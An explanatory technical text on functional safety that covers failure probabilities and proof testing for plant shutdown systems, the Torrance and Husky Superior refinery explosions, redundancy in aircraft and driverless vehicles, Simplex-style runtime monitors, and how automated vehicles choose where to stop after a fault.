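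The total is about 0.0022, of which the valves contribute 0.0015, the logic solver 0.0004 and the sensors 0.0003. Perfect sensors would reduce the total by only about 13 per cent. Leaving out common-cause failures would lower the total to 0.0007 and wrongly put the function in SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

The calculation also depends on the failure rate, which can vary widely between sources. One manufacturer gives 0.032 to 0.041 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for its pressure transmitter, while an industry handbook gives 2.0 for pressure transmitters in general. A single transmitter tested yearly would have a PFD of about 0.0002 using the manufacturer's rate and 0.009 using the handbook's.

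Lundteigen explains that manufacturers often exclude failures caused by installation and use from their figures, and hear little from customers after the guarantee expires. These figures are useful for comparing products, but the handbook is a better guide to what will happen in a plant. A company's own records may be better still if it has enough equipment to produce meaningful numbers.

IEC 61511 requires minimum levels of redundancy as well as the calculation. A SIL 3 function generally has to keep working after any one device has failed. This requirement applies even if a device's data sheet lists a very low failure rate.

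### Finding hidden failures with proof tests

A *proof test* is a regular test for failures that staff would not otherwise notice. To test a pressure transmitter, a technician closes a valve to isolate it from the process, and the control room blocks the shutdown signal so that the test does not stop the plant. The technician then pumps the pressure up to the trip point and asks the control room whether the logic solver responded correctly. Afterwards they must undo each step. If the technician forgets and leaves the isolating valves closed on all three transmitters, the test has created a common-cause failure.

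Testing twice as often halves the PFD of a single channel, provided the test finds every failure. Real tests do not. If a test finds a fraction *C* of the dangerous failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after *L* hours, the formula becomes

PFD ≈ *Cλτ*/2 + (1 − *C*)*λL*/2

If the yearly test in the example finds 90 per cent of failures and the overhaul takes place every ten years, the PFD rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083. The 10 per cent of failures that the test misses contribute slightly more to the PFD than the other 90 per cent, because they remain hidden for much longer.

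Shutdown valves are particularly awkward to test because closing one completely usually stops production. Many plants therefore use a *partial stroke test*, which moves the valve only part of the way, such as 20 per cent. This can show that the valve is not stuck, but to find out whether it would seal, staff need to close it fully and check for leaks.

Testing valves one by one can also miss problems that appear only in a real shutdown. In Lundteigen's example, many valves draw on the same hydraulic or air supply at once during a plant-wide shutdown. Each valve may pass its own test even though the supply is too weak to move them all.

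### Why plants choose two-out-of-three

One-out-of-two voting has a slightly lower PFD than two-out-of-three and needs one fewer sensor, but a false reading from either sensor shuts down the plant. With two-out-of-three voting, a single false reading does not cause a shutdown.

Let *s* be the number of false trip signals each sensor produces per year, and *r* the time, in years, that staff take to repair a faulty sensor. The number of spurious trips per year is approximately

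One-out-of-two: (2 − *β*)*s*

Two-out-of-three: 6[(1 − *β*)*s*]<sup>2</sup>*r* + *βs*

The first term for two-out-of-three is small because a second sensor has to fail while the first is still awaiting repair. Its factor is 6 because any of the three sensors can fail first, and either of the other two can follow. The second term covers false signals with a common cause, such as an electrical surge.

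Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years, repairs take three days, and the common-cause share is again 5 per cent. The comparison also includes *two-out-of-two* voting, in which both sensors must agree.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00024 | 5 years |
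| Two-out-of-two | 0.0085 | About 190 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00029 | About 180 years |

Two-out-of-two voting avoids most spurious trips, but it is almost twice as likely as a single sensor to miss a real emergency. Two-out-of-three is nearly as reliable as one-out-of-two and has about 36 times fewer spurious trips. This advantage depends on prompt repairs. If staff left a faulty sensor in place for a year, the plant would have a spurious trip more than once every 20 years.

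The third sensor also makes maintenance easier. When one sensor fails or a technician removes it for testing, the logic solver can switch to one-out-of-two voting on the remaining pair, so the plant stays protected and keeps running.

### A trip has its own risks

Spurious trips are expensive because they interrupt production. A trip is also a safety problem, because shutdown and restart are hazardous. Temperatures and pressures change quickly, operators follow procedures they seldom use, and they may need to bypass some protections to restart the plant. For example, a function that shuts down a pump at low flow would prevent the pump from starting unless operators bypassed it.

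Process engineers often say that about half of all process-safety incidents happen during start-up, shutdown and other infrequent operations. This is a rule of thumb, and the true share depends on what counts as an incident and as an infrequent operation. If the rule is right and a plant spends 5 per cent of its time in these phases, an incident is about 19 times as likely in an hour of them as in an hour of normal running.

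The risk that a spurious trip causes an accident can reverse the choice between voting arrangements. Suppose the vessel needs its shutdown function once in ten years and, for simplicity, has no relief valve. Two-out-of-three voting has a slightly higher PFD than one-out-of-two, so it would lead to about 0.000005 more explosions a year, but it would avoid 0.19 spurious trips a year. It is the safer choice if each trip and restart has more than about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing an equally serious accident. With the PDS method's higher common-cause figure, the threshold is about 1 in 7,000.

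A partial shutdown can reduce the risk and cost of restarting. The plant stays in a standby mode, with some equipment running and much of its material still inside, until staff have fixed the problem. It can then restart sooner than after a full shutdown. The standby mode becomes the fallback state, and it may need several barriers to keep it safe.

### Torrance, 2015: a standby mode that was not safe

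On 18 February 2015, an explosion destroyed much of a pollution-control device at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

The accident happened in a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The catalyst circulates between a reactor, where it mixes with oil vapour and becomes coated with carbon, and a regenerator, where air burns the carbon off. Slide valves in the pipes between the two vessels control the flow of catalyst and help keep the oil vapour away from the air.

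Gas from the regenerator passes through an expander, a turbine that recovers energy. The gas then enters an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with electrically charged plates. The plates produce sparks in normal use, so flammable vapour must never reach them.

On 16 February, vibration in the expander reached its limit, and the control system automatically put the unit into a standby mode called "Safe Park". The oil feed stopped, the slide valves closed and steam flowed into the reactor. Hydrocarbons remained in the main distillation column, which was connected to the reactor. The precipitator stayed on to comply with limits on dust emissions.

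Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the precipitator. Catalyst would pile up on the closed slide valves and form a plug, and steam would keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the column so that nothing could flow back.

The first barrier failed within minutes. The valve that carried used catalyst to the regenerator closed as commanded, but the catalyst drained through it. Over six years of use, the abrasive catalyst had worn a hole of about 100 square centimetres in the valve. ExxonMobil had tested the valve by partly closing it during normal operation, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal. An internal document had predicted that erosion might prevent it from sealing after four or five years.

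Operators tried four times to restart the expander, then decided to open it and look inside. To do this without a full shutdown, managers reused a "Variance", a permit to depart from the usual isolation rules, written for a similar job in 2012. The Variance specified at least 2,000 pounds of steam per hour, but nobody had calculated whether that was enough. An operator told investigators about asking the supervisor whether the figure should be much higher and hearing that the engineers had checked it.

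The 2012 job had gone well, but that time the catalyst plug had held and the pressure in the column had been about half as high. In 2015, a leaking heat exchanger was adding light hydrocarbons to the column and raising its pressure.

On the morning of the explosion, workers found steam escaping from a pipe joint they needed to reach, a sign that the slide valve was leaking. In notes from that morning, a manager asked, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued, and the supervisor had the main steam flow reduced from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds per hour so that the workers could reach the joint. The reduced flow was still well above the permitted minimum, but the pressure in the reactor fell below that in the column. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator.

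A worker's gas alarm went off at 8:07. More alarms followed at about 8:40, and operators evacuated the area and increased the steam, but the precipitator exploded at 8:48. Its gas detectors had given no warning because they measured only carbon monoxide. Engineers had assumed that any hydrocarbons would partly burn in the hot regenerator and produce carbon monoxide, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn them.

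Four contractors needed first aid for injuries suffered while running away. A large piece of debris landed near tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid but did not break them. The refinery ran at reduced capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

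The staff wrongly assumed that the unit could safely stay in Safe Park while people worked on it. They took the valve's closed position as evidence of a catalyst plug, and the steam flow as evidence of sufficient pressure. Instruments that measured the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly would have shown that the barriers had failed. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for operating safely in it. It had also set no limits at which operators had to shut the unit down completely.

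The company had some reason to stay in Safe Park. It wanted a quick restart and believed that a full shutdown would be more dangerous for its workers. Shutdowns are hazardous, but the company's comparison of the risks depended on working barriers, and nobody repeated it after the first barrier failed.

The CSB made ten recommendations, most of them to ExxonMobil and the refinery's new owner. It recommended that ExxonMobil write procedures for every operating mode of its cracking units, including standby, and have a mixed team that includes an experienced operator review each Variance. Both companies should specify what each safety-critical device must do in every mode and how to test that it can. They should also assess the risk before running such equipment past its maintenance date. The new owner should prevent the precipitator from igniting flammable gas in any mode, including gas that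 contains no carbon monoxide. The agency closed the recommendation on standby procedures as "Acceptable Action" in January 2021 (CSB, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2021).

### Husky Superior, 2018: an explosion during a planned shutdown

The same type of unit exploded at the Husky Energy refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, on 26 April 2018, during a planned shutdown for maintenance. CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* describes how workers stopped the oil feed at 5:40 a.m. and used steam to clear the unit. Hydrocarbons remained in the equipment downstream, and air remained in the regenerator.

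At Superior, as at Torrance, the slide valve for used catalyst had worn so badly that it could leak when closed. Hydrocarbons had leaked into the air side of the unit at Torrance, but at Superior air leaked into the hydrocarbon side and formed an explosive mixture. Two vessels that normally recovered useful hydrocarbons from gas blew apart.

The explosion threw metal fragments up to 1,200 feet, and one punctured a storage tank. About 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt spilled and caught fire, according to Inspectioneering's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion* (2022). The accident injured 36 workers, caused about $550 million in damage and forced more than 2,500 residents to evacuate, according to CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* (2022). More workers could have been injured, but the explosion happened during a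 scheduled break, when many had left the unit.

It was wrong to assume that stopping the feed and closing the slide valves would keep air and hydrocarbons apart while the unit shut down. The unit still contained hydrocarbons, and a closed valve let air in. The refinery needed safeguards that did not depend on a tight valve. Insurance Journal's *Regulators* (2023) lists two that were missing: a steam barrier in the cracking unit and a procedure for purging air from the equipment.

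Chemical Processing's *CSB* (2023) reports that Husky's staff did not adequately understand the hazards of shutting down the unit, partly because the refinery relied on its own limited knowledge instead of consulting outside experts. They could also have learned from the Torrance accident, since the CSB had published its findings, including warnings about worn slide valves, less than a year earlier.

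The agency made 16 recommendations after the Superior explosion, ten of them to the refinery and its new owner, Cenovus Energy. According to Safety News Alert, the agency recommended that the refinery establish safeguards against explosions during start-up, shutdown and similar operations, introduce an inspection and maintenance programme that deals with slide-valve erosion, and decide when during a shutdown operators should stop the compressors that handle the unit's hydrocarbon gas. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* includes a further recommendation that the American Petroleum Institute expand its industry guidance on designing, maintaining and testing these slide valves.

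## Keeping enough of the system working to reach the fallback state

A heavy truck's parking brakes work much like a plant's shutdown valve, with springs that apply them when the air pressure drops. But a truck that lost air and power on a motorway would stop wherever its momentum took it, with nothing steering it.

To reach a better stopping place after a fault, a vehicle has to keep driving, at least crudely, until it stops. It needs sensors to find a clear path, a computer to plan the manoeuvre, steering and brakes to carry it out, and electricity for all of them. A truck with two steering motors but only one battery can still lose its steering to a single battery fault.

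*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Lala, 2019) points out that a road vehicle has an easier task than an aircraft because it needs to work only briefly and in a limited way after a fault. Car designers therefore plan for one fault at a time, while aircraft designers plan for several, according to *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021), a thesis on control computers for automated cars. Cost also matters, since few car buyers would pay for as many backup components as an airliner has.

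### Two channels that check themselves

A *fail-silent* channel stops sending commands when it develops a fault, so it does not interfere with a working channel. Two fail-silent channels can therefore form a fail-operational system, or a fail-degraded one if the backup is weaker, as with the two steering motors in the first section.

A typical handover, using methods that Schorn describes, has four steps.

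1. The primary channel drives and checks itself. For example, two processors run the same instructions in *lockstep* while a circuit compares their results, and a *watchdog* timer catches a program that has frozen.
2. When a check fails, the primary channel shuts off its own output.
3. The secondary channel notices that the primary's regular "I am alive" messages have stopped.
4. The secondary channel takes over and brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition, because it no longer has a backup itself.

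Suppose the messages come every 10 milliseconds and the secondary channel takes over after three are missing. A car at 30 metres per second travels about a metre in those 30 milliseconds, which is usually tolerable. Switching after one missing message would be quicker, but a brief network delay could then cause a needless handover.

The backup can run all the time, which uses energy and wears it out, or start when needed, which takes time. Schorn describes a compromise in which the backup stays on standby but receives regular copies of the primary's data. Schorn built a laboratory prototype with two self-checking channels, injected faults into it, and judged the measured handover time acceptable for real vehicles.

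The backup may only need to reach a safe stop, so a full driving computer can be paired with a simpler, cheaper "limp-home" system instead of a duplicate. Stolte and colleagues describe one called Safe Halt. While everything works, the main system keeps sending Safe Halt an emergency path and a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main system fails, Safe Halt follows the latest path and uses its own obstacle detection to avoid a collision. It doesn't have to plan a path itself, but it depends on the main system having sent a good one before failing.

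A two-channel design depends on self-checks, because the backup will not take over from a faulty channel that keeps sending plausible but wrong commands unless a check detects the fault. Running two processors in lockstep catches a miscalculation by one of them but not a programming error, because both processors make the same mistake and their results agree. The part that chooses between the channels also has to keep working after the fault. Stolte and colleagues require a fail-operational selector for Safe Halt. In some other designs, the steering and brakes make the choice, following the main channel while it sends commands and the backup otherwise.

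### Three channels with a vote

In a system with three channels, two working channels can outvote a faulty one, as sensors do in a process plant. All three channels calculate the same command, and a voter passes on the majority result or the middle value. Control does not have to switch to another channel, so the fault may not disturb the motion of the vehicle or aircraft.

If each channel works throughout a trip with probability *R*, and failures are independent, at least two of the three work with probability

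*R*<sub>three</sub> = *R*<sup>3</sup> + 3*R*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *R*) = 3*R*<sup>2</sup> − 2*R*<sup>3</sup>

If each channel fails on average once per 10,000 hours, a single channel fails on about one in 1,000 ten-hour flights, while the voted system fails on about three in a million. Without repair, three voted channels become less reliable than one once *R* falls below one half, which happens after about 6,900 hours in this example.

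Voting assumes that at most one channel is wrong. If a software error makes two channels wrong in the same way, they outvote the correct one. After one channel has failed completely, a disagreement between the remaining two shows that something is wrong but not which channel to trust, so many designs also add self-checks. The voter needs a backup too. Schorn also notes that channels should be independent but have to exchange data to ensure that they are working from the same inputs, and a fault can spread through each exchange.

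Having separate teams write the program for each channel can reduce shared software errors, but the programs may still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so multiplying the versions' failure probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that they fail together.

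Self-checking pairs and voting can both keep a system working long enough to reach the fallback state. Lala lists three designs from the jumbo jets of the early 1970s, which could land automatically in zero visibility. The Boeing 747 had three analogue computers. The DC-10 had two channels, each with a pair of computers that disconnected after a fault. The Lockheed L-1011 also had two self-checking pairs, but with digital computers. All three designs needed extreme reliability for only two or three minutes, much like a car pulling over.

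### The Boeing 777's control modes

An airliner that relies on computers throughout the flight needs more redundancy. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilots' controls send electrical signals, and computers work out how to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes, for nine in total. Schorn notes that the electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths are also triply redundant.

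Boeing planned to have separate teams write the software. Its engineer Y. C. Yeh later explained that the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing no longer considered them independent. The company went back to a single program and used three different compilers to translate it for the three types of processor. This protects against an error in a processor or compiler, but not against an error in the program.

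The 777 has simpler control modes for when the computers or their data fail.

| Mode | When the aircraft uses it | What still works | What the pilots lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No serious fault | Full computer control, with protections that resist stalls, excessive speed and steep banking | Nothing |
| Secondary | The computers lack good data, such as airspeed | The computers use simpler rules to move the surfaces | The autopilot and the protections |
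| Direct | All three computers fail, or the pilots disconnect them | Separate electronics pass the pilots' commands to the surfaces | The flight computers' help as well |
| Mechanical backup | All electrical power fails | Cables move the tailplane and two panels on the wings | Nearly all normal control |

Mechanical backup is meant only to keep the aircraft straight and level until the crew can restore power. The pilots' job therefore gets harder as more equipment fails, which is the problem Bainbridge described. But this design can still rely, as a last resort, on a trained person already at the controls, while a driverless truck has to reach its fallback state without one.

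In August 2005, a software error defeated some of this redundancy on a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing out of Perth. The aircraft pitched up on autopilot and slowed until its stall warning sounded. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the problem to a unit that combines readings from six accelerometers. The unit had stopped using one accelerometer after it failed four years earlier. When another failed, the software error caused the unit to use the first one's false readings again. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed safely.

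Redundant sensors help only if the software uses them. Boeing's 737 Max had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but its MCAS software, which could automatically push the nose down, used only one per flight. Lala identifies this as a single point of failure. False readings could activate MCAS every five seconds until the pilots switched it off or the readings returned to normal. Two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors.

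### Redundant hardware in driverless vehicles

Developers of driverless vehicles duplicate many of the same functions. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, published shortly before the company planned to run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, lists redundant steering, braking, computing, communication, power management and energy storage.

| | Boeing 777 | Aurora truck |
|---|---|---|
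| Computing | Three computers with three processors each | Redundant computers |
| Power | Triple electrical and hydraulic supplies | Redundant power management and energy storage |
| Movement | Two or three actuators on each main control surface | Redundant steering and braking |
| Time needed after a fault | Up to several hours | Usually minutes |
| Last resort | Pilots | The truck's own minimal-risk manoeuvre |

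Aurora's fault management software runs continuous health checks and links each type of failure to a response engineers chose in advance. After a tyre blowout, for example, the truck should detect the damage, check what else still works, and pull over when it is safe. Aurora considers it very unlikely that a main system and its backup would fail together for the same reason, but its discussion of redundancy gives no figure, so an outsider can confirm that the truck has backups but not how independent they are.

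Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes how its robotaxi, a modified Hyundai Ioniq 5, keeps its backup systems separate. The controllers have independent power supplies and communication paths. Braking, steering and the steering-angle sensors are redundant. The vehicle can start braking if it loses its redundant communications with the controller that links the driving system to the car. Emergency braking has dedicated sensors and control hardware, so it may still work if the main system misses an obstacle. When Motional published the document, its passenger service in Las Vegas still had human supervision.

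Another developer, Kodiak, uses three brake actuators and two steering actuators on its truck, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics enhances autonomous truck safety with NXP tech* describes a separate computer that controls these actuators and can stop the truck if the main driving system fails. These accounts all come from the developers themselves and include little information about how often the backups work when needed.

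### The chance of a second failure

Suppose a vehicle has two channels and the first has just failed. The probability of losing the function before the vehicle stops is roughly

*P*<sub>loss</sub> ≈ *β* + *λt*

where *β* is the common-cause share, as in the plant formulas, *λ* is the second channel's failure rate, and *t* is the time the vehicle still needs. If the second channel fails once per 10,000 hours and the vehicle needs one minute to stop, then

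*λt* = (1/10,000) × (1/60) ≈ 0.0000017

The chance of the backup failing independently during the fallback is less than two in a million. But if 2 per cent of failures affect both channels (*β* = 0.02), a common-cause failure is about 12,000 times as likely. The backup would have to run for 200 hours before an independent failure became as likely.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, though it is within the 1 to 10 per cent that Lundteigen's checklist gives for plant equipment. If the first channel also fails once per 10,000 hours, the vehicle loses the function about once every 500,000 hours. Schorn gives a requirement of one failure per billion hours. Lala calculates that American road traffic in 2016 killed about one person for every two million hours of driving, so if the function is steering, this vehicle would lose it about four times as often as that. The rate is clearly too high, even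 though not every loss would kill someone.

The formula also assumes that the first channel stops sending output when it fails and that the backup was working beforehand. A more complete calculation includes the cases where the first channel keeps sending output after it fails or the backup was not working beforehand.

| How the vehicle loses the function | Assumption | Probability after a first failure |
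|---|---|---|
| One cause disables both channels | 2 per cent of failures | 0.02 |
| The faulty channel keeps sending commands | Self-checks miss 1 per cent of faults | 0.01 |
| The backup had already failed unnoticed | Tests every 100 driving hours | 0.005 |
| The backup fails during the stop | One minute to stop | 0.0000017 |

A designer should therefore work on the first three rows before trying to shorten the stop. Separate batteries reduce the common-cause share, and better self-checks catch more faulty commands. Testing the backup before every two-hour trip, instead of every 100 hours, would cut the third figure from 0.005 to 0.0001.

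A vehicle with a healthy backup can therefore also drive a little further to reach a better stopping place. Taking ten minutes instead of one raises the chance that the backup fails on the way to only 0.000017. This argument fails if the first fault is spreading, as a battery fire or a water leak might, because the backup is then much more likely to fail than normal.

By the same arithmetic, aircraft need more channels than cars. If there were no common causes, missed faults or hidden failures, a car that stops within a minute would lose both channels about 0.17 times per billion hours, which meets Schorn's requirement. An aircraft three hours from a runway would lose both about 30 times per billion hours, so it would need a third channel.

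### A simple controller that watches a complex one

Identical software can make *β* close to 1 for programming errors, even when engineers carefully separate the wires. The *Simplex architecture* deals with this by using a backup controller that is different from the main one. The main controller performs well but is too complex to verify fully, the backup is simple enough to verify, and a monitor switches control between them. Engineers originally developed this architecture to update control software while a system was running. *Run-time assurance* is a broader term for methods that check a system in operation and step in when it approaches danger.

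The monitor lets the complex controller continue only if the simple controller could still reach a safe stop from every situation the complex controller could cause before the next check. The monitor does not have to identify the cause of the complex controller's misbehavior, so Simplex can handle some failures that are not faults in Stolte and colleagues' sense, such as a working camera system misinterpreting an unfamiliar road.

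For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 5 m/s². The monitor checks ten times a second, and the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks. In the worst case, the car will be 2 metres closer at the next check and travelling at 20.2 metres per second. It would then need

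20.2<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 5) ≈ 40.8 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller if the obstacle is less than about 43 metres away.

On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the distance rises to 70 metres. If the monitor still uses the dry-road figure, it switches too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h, even though both controllers work as designed. Always using the wet-road figure would be safe in both conditions, but on a dry road the monitor would switch 27 metres earlier than necessary.

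The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the American F-16 fighter, in use since 2014, shows how designers can balance the two errors. Here the pilot plays the role of the complex controller. The system compares a predicted recovery path with a terrain map, and if the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It waits until nearly the last moment because pilots often fly low on purpose and would not trust a system that kept interrupting them. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness.

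Simplex also fails if its parts share too much. A shared distance sensor can defeat it, just as a shared transmitter defeats a plant's shutdown. If everything runs on one computer, an operating system crash can stop both controllers at once. Schorn describes a version that puts the monitor and simple controller on a separate processor. Its designers assume that processor will rarely fail. Where failures are not rare enough, Schorn suggests tripling the safety hardware and having the three copies vote.

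### Monitors for learned controllers

Simplex has attracted new interest because many controllers now learn their behaviour from data, and engineers cannot predict everything such a controller will do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, argues that testing and verification before deployment will always be incomplete in open environments. It proposes letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. The difficult part is then building a monitor that can tell when they no longer hold. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) examines two applications and stresses that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each.

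*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the wet-road example, where one fixed limit is either too risky or too cautious. It uses mobile robots that follow a path, each with several simple controllers. Engineers identify in advance each controller's *region of attraction*, the states from which it reliably returns the robot to its path. While the robot is moving, the software constructs a safe region that suits the current conditions and chooses among the simple controllers. A larger safe region gives the complex controller more freedom before the monitor has to step in.

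The researchers tested the design by injecting faults and by using a complex controller that had learned by imitating examples of the desired behaviour. The robots stayed safe under the injected faults, and the monitor protected them from the learned controller's mistakes. This is good evidence that the switching works for path following. A driverless car is a harder case, because its safe region also depends on what other road users do, and fault injection covers only the faults that researchers choose to inject.

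A monitor that checks a vehicle's position and speed cannot help if the perception software has failed to detect a pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex architecture to perception, and lets the verified part share information with the learned part. An earlier design for low-level control, Neural Simplex, similarly passed limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. Sharing in this direction is less risky than the reverse because the verified part does not depend on the learned part. If it relied on the learned part's detections, it could miss any pedestrian the learned part missed.

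## How a driverless vehicle brings itself to a stop

A driverless vehicle with working backups can usually keep driving for a few minutes after a fault. It uses that time for its minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it detects that it has to stop, checks what it can still do, chooses a stopping place, warns other road users, brakes, and secures itself once stationary.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding requirements for most of these steps. It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. None of these vehicles may rely on a driver to take over while they are moving.

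### Recognising the need to stop

*Automated vehicles* lists nearly 30 reasons for starting the manoeuvre and sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Problems inside the operational design domain | A crash, a hardware fault, a software error, a power failure, a lost radio connection, sudden fog or ice, an object on the road |
| Reaching the edge of the domain | Unreliable information from the sensors, incorrect road markings, a driver who does not take over when the vehicle leaves the domain |
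| Events the designers did not expect or allow for | A hazard more severe than they assumed, a very rare combination of events, conditions that have changed since the last software update, passengers who misbehave |

A vehicle can often predict that it is about to leave its domain. The EU regulation requires it to anticipate such exits, so a vehicle that cannot drive in fog might leave the motorway before it reaches a fog bank. A power failure happens without warning. The third group of reasons is the most troublesome, because the vehicle may not detect that anything is wrong. For *Automated vehicles*, up to eight experts worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions, asking at each point what could happen next. They concluded that the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition in most cases, but that in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its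 own design limits.

The European Commission names four triggers for a stop: a failure that prevents the system from driving, reaching the edge of the operational design domain, a crash, and a request from a passenger. After a smaller fault, the vehicle has to respond safely, for example by slowing down, but does not have to stop.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. For example, a positioning error can make a car briefly appear to have left its permitted area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added rules for cars that park themselves, lets the car continue immediately once it confirms that it is still inside.

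### Choosing a stopping place

The vehicle's remaining abilities determine which places it can reach. Better places generally require more of the vehicle to work, and for longer.

| Stopping place | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | Traffic behind; on a bend, the vehicle leaves its lane |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and a way to follow the lane | Traffic behind |
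| On the hard shoulder | The same, plus sensors that cover the side and rear | Fast traffic passing close by |
| Off the next exit | Almost everything, for several minutes | Another failure on the way |
| In a parking space | Almost everything, plus the ability to find a free space | Another failure on the way, then very little |

Whether a stop is safe depends as much on the road as on the vehicle. *Automated vehicles* treats stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe and the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop. Stopping in a lane is less dangerous in a town, partly because drivers there are more used to stationary vehicles, but the vehicle should still move out of the way if it can.

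An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society suggests a hierarchy of stopping places that runs from stopping on the spot, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. The order can change with the reason for stopping. For example, the hospital is an excellent choice if a passenger is having a heart attack, but a poor one if the car's brakes are failing.

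Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that vehicles need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because faults leave them with very different abilities. They start from the safety case, the developer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A developer can restrict this argument to the operational design domain only if the vehicle has a way to avoid driving outside it, and the minimal risk condition provides one. They rank the conditions by how much each restricts the vehicle. A robotaxi with one dirty camera could then finish its trip and return to the depot, while one that had lost all its sensors would stop in its lane. If there were only one condition, the designer would have to choose one that even the most badly damaged vehicle could reach, and the robotaxi with the dirty camera would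 have to use it too.

Some developers let the vehicle move down the hierarchy in stages. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, describes a framework that eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, published in 2019. In the framework's example, a motorway system that normally drives at up to 130 km/h can ask the driver to take over, can slow to 80 km/h, or can stop in its lane. The companies count driving at 80 km/h as a minimal risk condition, but SAE's definition excludes it because the vehicle has not stopped.

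### A car that has lost its backup brake

Suppose a driverless car on a motorway loses its backup brake. The main brake still works, but nothing would replace it if it failed. The car can stop in its lane immediately, drive for another 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, or drive for six minutes to a car park off the next exit.

The table compares these places using the sum from the second section, *R*<sub>reach</sub> + *r*<sub>hold</sub>*h* + *R*<sub>leave</sub>. All the figures are invented and are in serious crashes per million such stops.

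| Stopping place | Reaching it | Waiting there | Leaving it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 10 | 2,000 per hour × ½ hour = 1,000 | 50 | 1,060 |
| Hard shoulder | 5 | 40 per hour × 1 hour = 40 | 20 | 65 |
| Car park | 10 | 1 per hour × 1 hour = 1 | 1 | 12 |

The car park is the best choice, even though the car has to drive there without a backup brake. The example assumes that the main brake fails once per 10,000 hours and that half of the failures that occur while the car is moving cause a serious crash. Six minutes of driving therefore adds only 5 serious crashes per million stops. Lane changes and the exit road add the other 5.

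Stopping in the lane is the worst choice because the vehicle then has to wait there. Even if the police closed the lane within two minutes, the total would be about 127, almost twice the total for stopping on the hard shoulder.

If the main brake were about 13 times as likely to fail as the designer thinks, the hard shoulder would be as good as the car park. The risk could easily be that high if the backup brake failed because of a fluid leak that also affects the main brake. Stopping in the lane would become the better choice only if the main brake were likely to fail about once every four hours. A car that can still steer and detect its surroundings should therefore almost always try to leave the lane, but it needs to determine why the backup failed before it drives to the next exit.

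### Deciding whether a stopping place is acceptable

The best available place may still be too dangerous. According to *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable by considering how often vehicles perform the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. One way to combine the three is

risk per driving hour = *f* × (*R*<sub>reach</sub> + *r*<sub>hold</sub>/*μ* + *R*<sub>leave</sub>)

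where *f* is the number of stops per driving hour and *μ* is the resolving rate. A resolving rate of 2 per hour means that a stopped vehicle waits half an hour on average.

With the invented figures above, a car that stops in its lane once every 10,000 hours adds about 0.1 serious crashes per million driving hours. A car that stops on the hard shoulder once every 100 hours adds about 0.65. The second car stops in a much safer place but adds more than six times as much risk because it stops so often. A developer who considers only the stopping place might therefore increase risk by making the car stop at the slightest doubt.

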